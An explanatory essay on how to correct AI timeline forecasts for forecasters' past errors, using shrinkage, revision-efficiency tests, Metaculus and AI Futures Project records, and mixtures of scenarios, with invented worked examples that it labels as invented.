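Companies can most easily train AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR therefore added more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Meanwhile, progress on checkable tasks continued exponentially.

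Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's. But they also cite Trehan and Chopra, who found in 2026 that AI was weak at judging which ideas are promising and at carrying them out. In the AI companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. These test problems also differ from those that come up in training a real model.

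AI with poor research judgement could still produce the acceleration that METR found by carrying out people's ideas. But if AI can't help invent and choose ideas, the time people spend doing so limits the speed-up. If this used to take a tenth of researchers' time, labour can speed up at most tenfold, however quickly AI does everything else, and if it used to take a third, at most threefold.

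## How to correct an AI timeline for past forecast errors

Suppose a group of forecasters says an AI milestone is 48 months away, and AI progress has so far run 1.5 times as fast as the group predicted. Dividing 48 by 1.5 gives 32 months, but that probably corrects too much. A short record doesn't measure the group's bias exactly, and some of its past error was probably bad luck that won't recur. With the invented figures below, the corrected forecast should be about 40 months.

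### Working out the correction

An AI timeline has to be corrected using the past errors of the group that made it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Leaders of AI companies gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026, while the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave it the same chance of arriving by the late 2040s. The leaders have tended to predict too early and those superforecasters too late. Correcting the leaders' date for the superforecasters' errors would therefore make it earlier, when the leaders' own record suggests it should be later.

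We next calculate a pace ratio for each past forecast and take its logarithm. For an overdue milestone, we can use the ratio it would have if it arrived today, which is an upper limit. In the example, the log ratios of the group's nine forecasts have a mean of 0.405, which corresponds to a pace ratio of 1.5, and a standard deviation of 0.6.

Nine forecasts are worth less than nine pieces of evidence if their errors share a cause. If the correlation between any two errors is c, then N forecasts are worth

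n = N / (1 + (N − 1)·c)

independent ones. With c at 0.25, nine forecasts are worth three, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than four. Nobody knows c exactly, but counting separate causes gives a rough idea of n. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached soon after the 2022 survey, for example, amount to little more than one case.

The last step is to shrink the average towards no correction. Reviews of technology forecasts have found them early about as often as late, so "no bias" is a reasonable starting point. Suppose that before seeing the record we expect a group's bias to have a log spread of 0.3, which puts about two-thirds of groups between pace ratios of 0.74 and 1.35. Then

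corrected log ratio = 0.405 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²/3) = 0.174

This is a pace ratio of about 1.19, and 48/1.19 is about 40 months. The table shows how the result depends on the amount of evidence. The last column is for a group that also forecasts 48 months but whose past forecasts were too fast by the same factor, with a pace ratio of 0.67.

| Independent cases | Date if past forecasts were too slow | Date if they were too fast |
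|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 months | 52 months |
| 3 | 40 | 57 |
| 9 | 36 | 64 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 72 |

The starting spread is a judgement, and it matters. With 0.6 instead of 0.3, the slow group's date would move to 35 months.

People sometimes reason this way without a formula. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author was surprised by how good Anthropic's new Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's new Codex 5.2 were. This alone was not much reason to change a forecast, since some models are bound to beat expectations. The author revised the forecast after Opus 4.6 beat expectations too. However, the two Opus models came from the same company within a few months, so the surprises are not quite independent.

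### Correcting a forecast that ran too fast

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) applied a correction of this kind to their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They used the finding that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and wrote that if this continued, an *Automated Coder* would arrive in 2028. They define this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

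The group did not apply shrinkage to the 65%. Doing so with the spreads and three cases from the invented example would have raised it to 83%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's estimate had risen to 70–90% by August 2026, though the group had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Part of the gap between the scenario's pace and the actual pace does not reflect bias in the group's median forecasts, because the scenario follows the most likely dates, which are earlier than the medians.

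Past Metaculus forecasts also give a reason to move an AI timeline later. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* collected 259 AI questions and used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. It found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred, so any correction should be very small.

### What revisions can show

A forecaster's revisions may show, before the event happens, that the forecaster updates too slowly. Suppose an economist raises a forecast of next year's growth from 2% to 2.2% in March, and such a rise is usually followed by another of 0.1 points in April. The economist should have forecast 2.3% in March. Revisions of an efficient forecast are unrelated to earlier ones, because the forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knew.

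In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) found that successive revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another. These forecasters were reacting too slowly to news. If each revision to an AI timeline were in the same direction as the last and half as large, a move of 12 months would be followed by moves of 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, for a total of 24 months. The forecaster should have moved the date by all 24 months at once.

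The test needs many forecasts of the same event. The Bank of England's *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* used forecasts of the inflation rate on seven dates, typically with 23 monthly forecasts for each date. AGI is one event, and most people who forecast it have published only a few revisions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows that pooling events makes the test more powerful when each has few forecasts. Pooling would help less with AI milestones because the forecasts tend to move together.

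Correction is also difficult because a forecast date can move later simply because the milestone hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, so that the average wait is ten years. Over the next year, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't arrive and the expected date moves one year later, and a 10% chance that it arrives nine years earlier than expected. The average revision is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the forecast is efficient, but anyone who checks it before the milestone arrives will see only postponements. The average is zero only for revisions to the mean date, whereas most published AI dates are medians.

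### How Metaculus revised its dates

In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in about 50 years, according to 80,000 Hours. By December 2024, their median forecast was 2031. It hardly moved after that. In late 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave a date of 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

Slow updating and a series of real surprises could each have produced the long move towards earlier dates. The crowd also changed, and the median moves earlier when people who expect earlier dates join, even if nobody changes their mind. On a second Metaculus question, with an easier definition of general AI, the forecast went from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, then back to 2036 in spring 2022. In 2023 it reached January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

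A timeline can also be revised without its median date changing. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) once showed a median of April 2030 from about 1,500 forecasters, with a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026 and a 75% chance before April 2038. October 2026 passed without general AI. That alone would have moved the median to around 2033, by removing the first quarter of the distribution. The median is still April 2030, so other news or new forecasters must have moved it about three years earlier.

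Metaculus offers better data on questions with yes-or-no answers. *Is Metaculus slow to update?* examined about 1,000 of them and found that a rise in the forecast one day was usually followed by a fall the next. Changes tended to continue in the same direction only on the questions with the most forecasters, and the correlation there, about 0.1, is too small to justify a correction.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

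The AI Futures Project has published an unusually detailed record of how its forecasts have changed. The table gives the median AGI dates of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, where AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The dates are based on the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for April 2026, on the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

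| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028. Lifland's forecast date had therefore moved four years later in seven months, then at least four years earlier within a year.

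Some newspapers exaggerated the postponement. The Washington Post compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo's later median, although his median was later than that year from the start. The Guardian and others compared the same year with the output of the group's new model, which at the time used Lifland's estimates by default, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026.

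A changed view of how much AI would help before full coding automation helps explain both movements. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its date for full coding automation three to five years later, in significant part because the forecasters had come to expect less of this help. Eleven months later, METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic was much higher than the model had allowed for.

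Lifland's longer record provides slightly more data for the revision test. His median was 2060 in 2021 and fell in five steps to 2031 before it rose. Excluding small changes in January and August 2026, each revision went in the same direction as the one before it six times out of eight. Chance alone would produce at least that many matches about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence of slow updating. Correcting for it would also have been risky, because extending the trend toward earlier dates in April 2025, or the trend toward later dates in January 2026, would have moved the forecast the wrong way.

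Other forecasters made similar turns. In Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from early 2026, the host explains why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time the episode came out, opinion was already swinging back, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

### Correcting twice

Forecasters know about their past errors and often adjust for them. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistakes that made his early benchmark forecasts too slow. A reader who adjusts his newer forecasts for those mistakes would correct for them a second time. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, so a reader could make the same error with their newer forecasts.

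A forecast can also contain adjustments that its headline date doesn't show. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation for the Automated Coder starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. He assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, and their answers over time imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. These figures would give a date around May 2027. Kokotajlo suspected that the staff were too optimistic, and other researchers thought growth was slower. He therefore used an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months:

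log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 = 21 months

This moves the date to May 2028. Anyone who then adds another year because AI companies exaggerate has counted that exaggeration twice.

To avoid this, we can recalculate the old errors as if the group had already used its present method. Suppose the group in the first example now assumes growth 1.3 times as fast as it used to. Its past pace ratio would then have averaged 1.5/1.3 = 1.15. After we shrink this ratio, the 48 months become 45 instead of 40.

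### Carrying an error over to a different outcome

A set of forecasts can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out early in 2026 that AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the level *AI 2027* had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. Revenue later overtook the scenario. METR estimated that AI's contribution to progress had also overtaken it by November, although this measure differs somewhat from the research speed-up. A single pace ratio would have hidden these differences, and the ratio for research would soon have been out of date.

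Forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, but they were broadly right to expect no large effect on GDP or jobs by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect AGI late without expecting slow benchmark progress, if they think benchmarks reveal little about how close AGI is. Correcting these people's benchmark forecasts would not change their AGI date.

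Splitting a long forecast into parts helps limit the correction to the parts with a record of error. Suppose a group expects AI to gain an ability in 48 months and companies to need another 60 months to put it to use. If only the ability forecasts have a record of being too slow, only the 48 months should be divided by 1.19, which lowers the total from 108 months to about 100. Dividing all 108 months by 1.19 would give about 91, but it would treat benchmark errors as evidence that companies adopt technology faster than expected.

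There is hardly any record of past forecasts to use in correcting predictions about how automated AI research would affect the economy. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR ran it partly to find out where people disagree about these effects. Some people expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt that its effects would be so dramatic.

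### Moving the date when the range is the problem

In the first example, the past errors averaged 0.405 but varied by 0.6. The variation should affect the forecast more than the average does. Combining this variation with the remaining uncertainty about the group's bias gives a total log spread of 0.64. The corrected median is 40 months, with an 80% range of about 18 to 92 months. This range is somewhat too narrow, because three cases are too few to estimate the spread well.

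Suppose the group had stated an 80% range of 36 to 64 months. Dividing both ends by 1.19 gives 30 to 54 months. If the true spread is 0.64, that range will contain the outcome only about 35% of the time, so the forecast is still badly overconfident even though its median is right.

In August, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, lowered the probabilities from his version of the model because he thought they were too confident. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he reduced the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

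### One date or several paths

A wide range around one date still leaves out why the milestone might come early or late. An alternative is to give probabilities to different paths. In another invented example, a milestone needs 48 months of work at today's pace:

- There is a 40% chance that the pace doubles every year, so the work takes about 23 months.
- There is a 40% chance that the pace stays the same, so it takes 48 months.
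- There is a 20% chance that progress stalls after a year and falls to a quarter of today's pace, so it takes 156 months.

Each path has a log spread of 0.3 around its date, and the median of the mixture is about 40 months. The table compares the mixture with two single-path forecasts that have the same median.

| Forecast | Arrival within 24 months | Within 60 months | Within 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
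| One date, log spread 0.3 | 4% | 91% | almost 100% |
| One date, log spread 0.64 | 21% | 74% | 96% |
| Mixture of three paths | 23% | 71% | 84% |

Over the next five years, the wide single forecast is almost as good as the mixture. The main difference is that the single forecast assigns almost no probability to AI taking more than ten years.

With the mixture, forecasters can also calculate how far to move the forecast when new evidence arrives, which they can't do with a single date. Suppose that after a year, researchers measure a doubling of the pace. The chance of that measurement was 80% on the accelerating path and 10% on each of the others. The probability of the accelerating path therefore rises from 40% to 84%, and the median falls from 40 months after the original forecast to about 25.

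Forecasters at the AI Futures Project predict the date of the Automated Coder using a weighted mixture of three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates in August, which made him slightly more confident. But methods that extend recent trends can agree and still all fail to predict a stall. The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

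The ranges published by Lifland and colleagues suggest that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland disagree mostly about how late an Automated Coder might arrive if progress is slow. Kokotajlo and Halstead give a 10% chance of one by January 2027, and Lifland gives the same chance by June 2027. Their 90% dates are much further apart, with Kokotajlo's at April 2030, Halstead's at January 2050 and Lifland's at October 2070.

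### Preparing for an early date

Preparing for early arrival can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Suppose a government can spend $10 million now on measures that would prevent $100 million of damage if the milestone arrives within 24 months but would be useless if it arrives later. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 10%. Under the mixture, the chance is 23%, so the government should prepare, even though the measures will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Under the narrow single forecast, which has the same median, the chance is only 4%, so it should not.

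80,000 Hours argues that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of a consensus is no reason to do nothing. The AI Futures Project says it has held since April 2025 both that the world should prepare for AGI soon and that nobody can confidently name the year it will arrive. When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events will move at least that quickly.

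Some preparations are still partly useful if AI comes late. Better computer security, for example, also protects against ordinary criminals. If half of the $10 million would still be useful, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. A measure that takes 18 months to set up has to start while early arrival still seems unlikely, but one that takes a month can wait for better evidence.

For other decisions, acting too early is the worse mistake. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, they would now have a shortage, because AI has not replaced them. A hospital should want strong evidence before it closes a training programme, even if the same forecast is enough to justify buying better security. Forecasters should therefore not adjust their probabilities to account for the consequences of being wrong. Shifting the median to 24 months to encourage preparation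 may improve the government's decision but worsen the hospital's.
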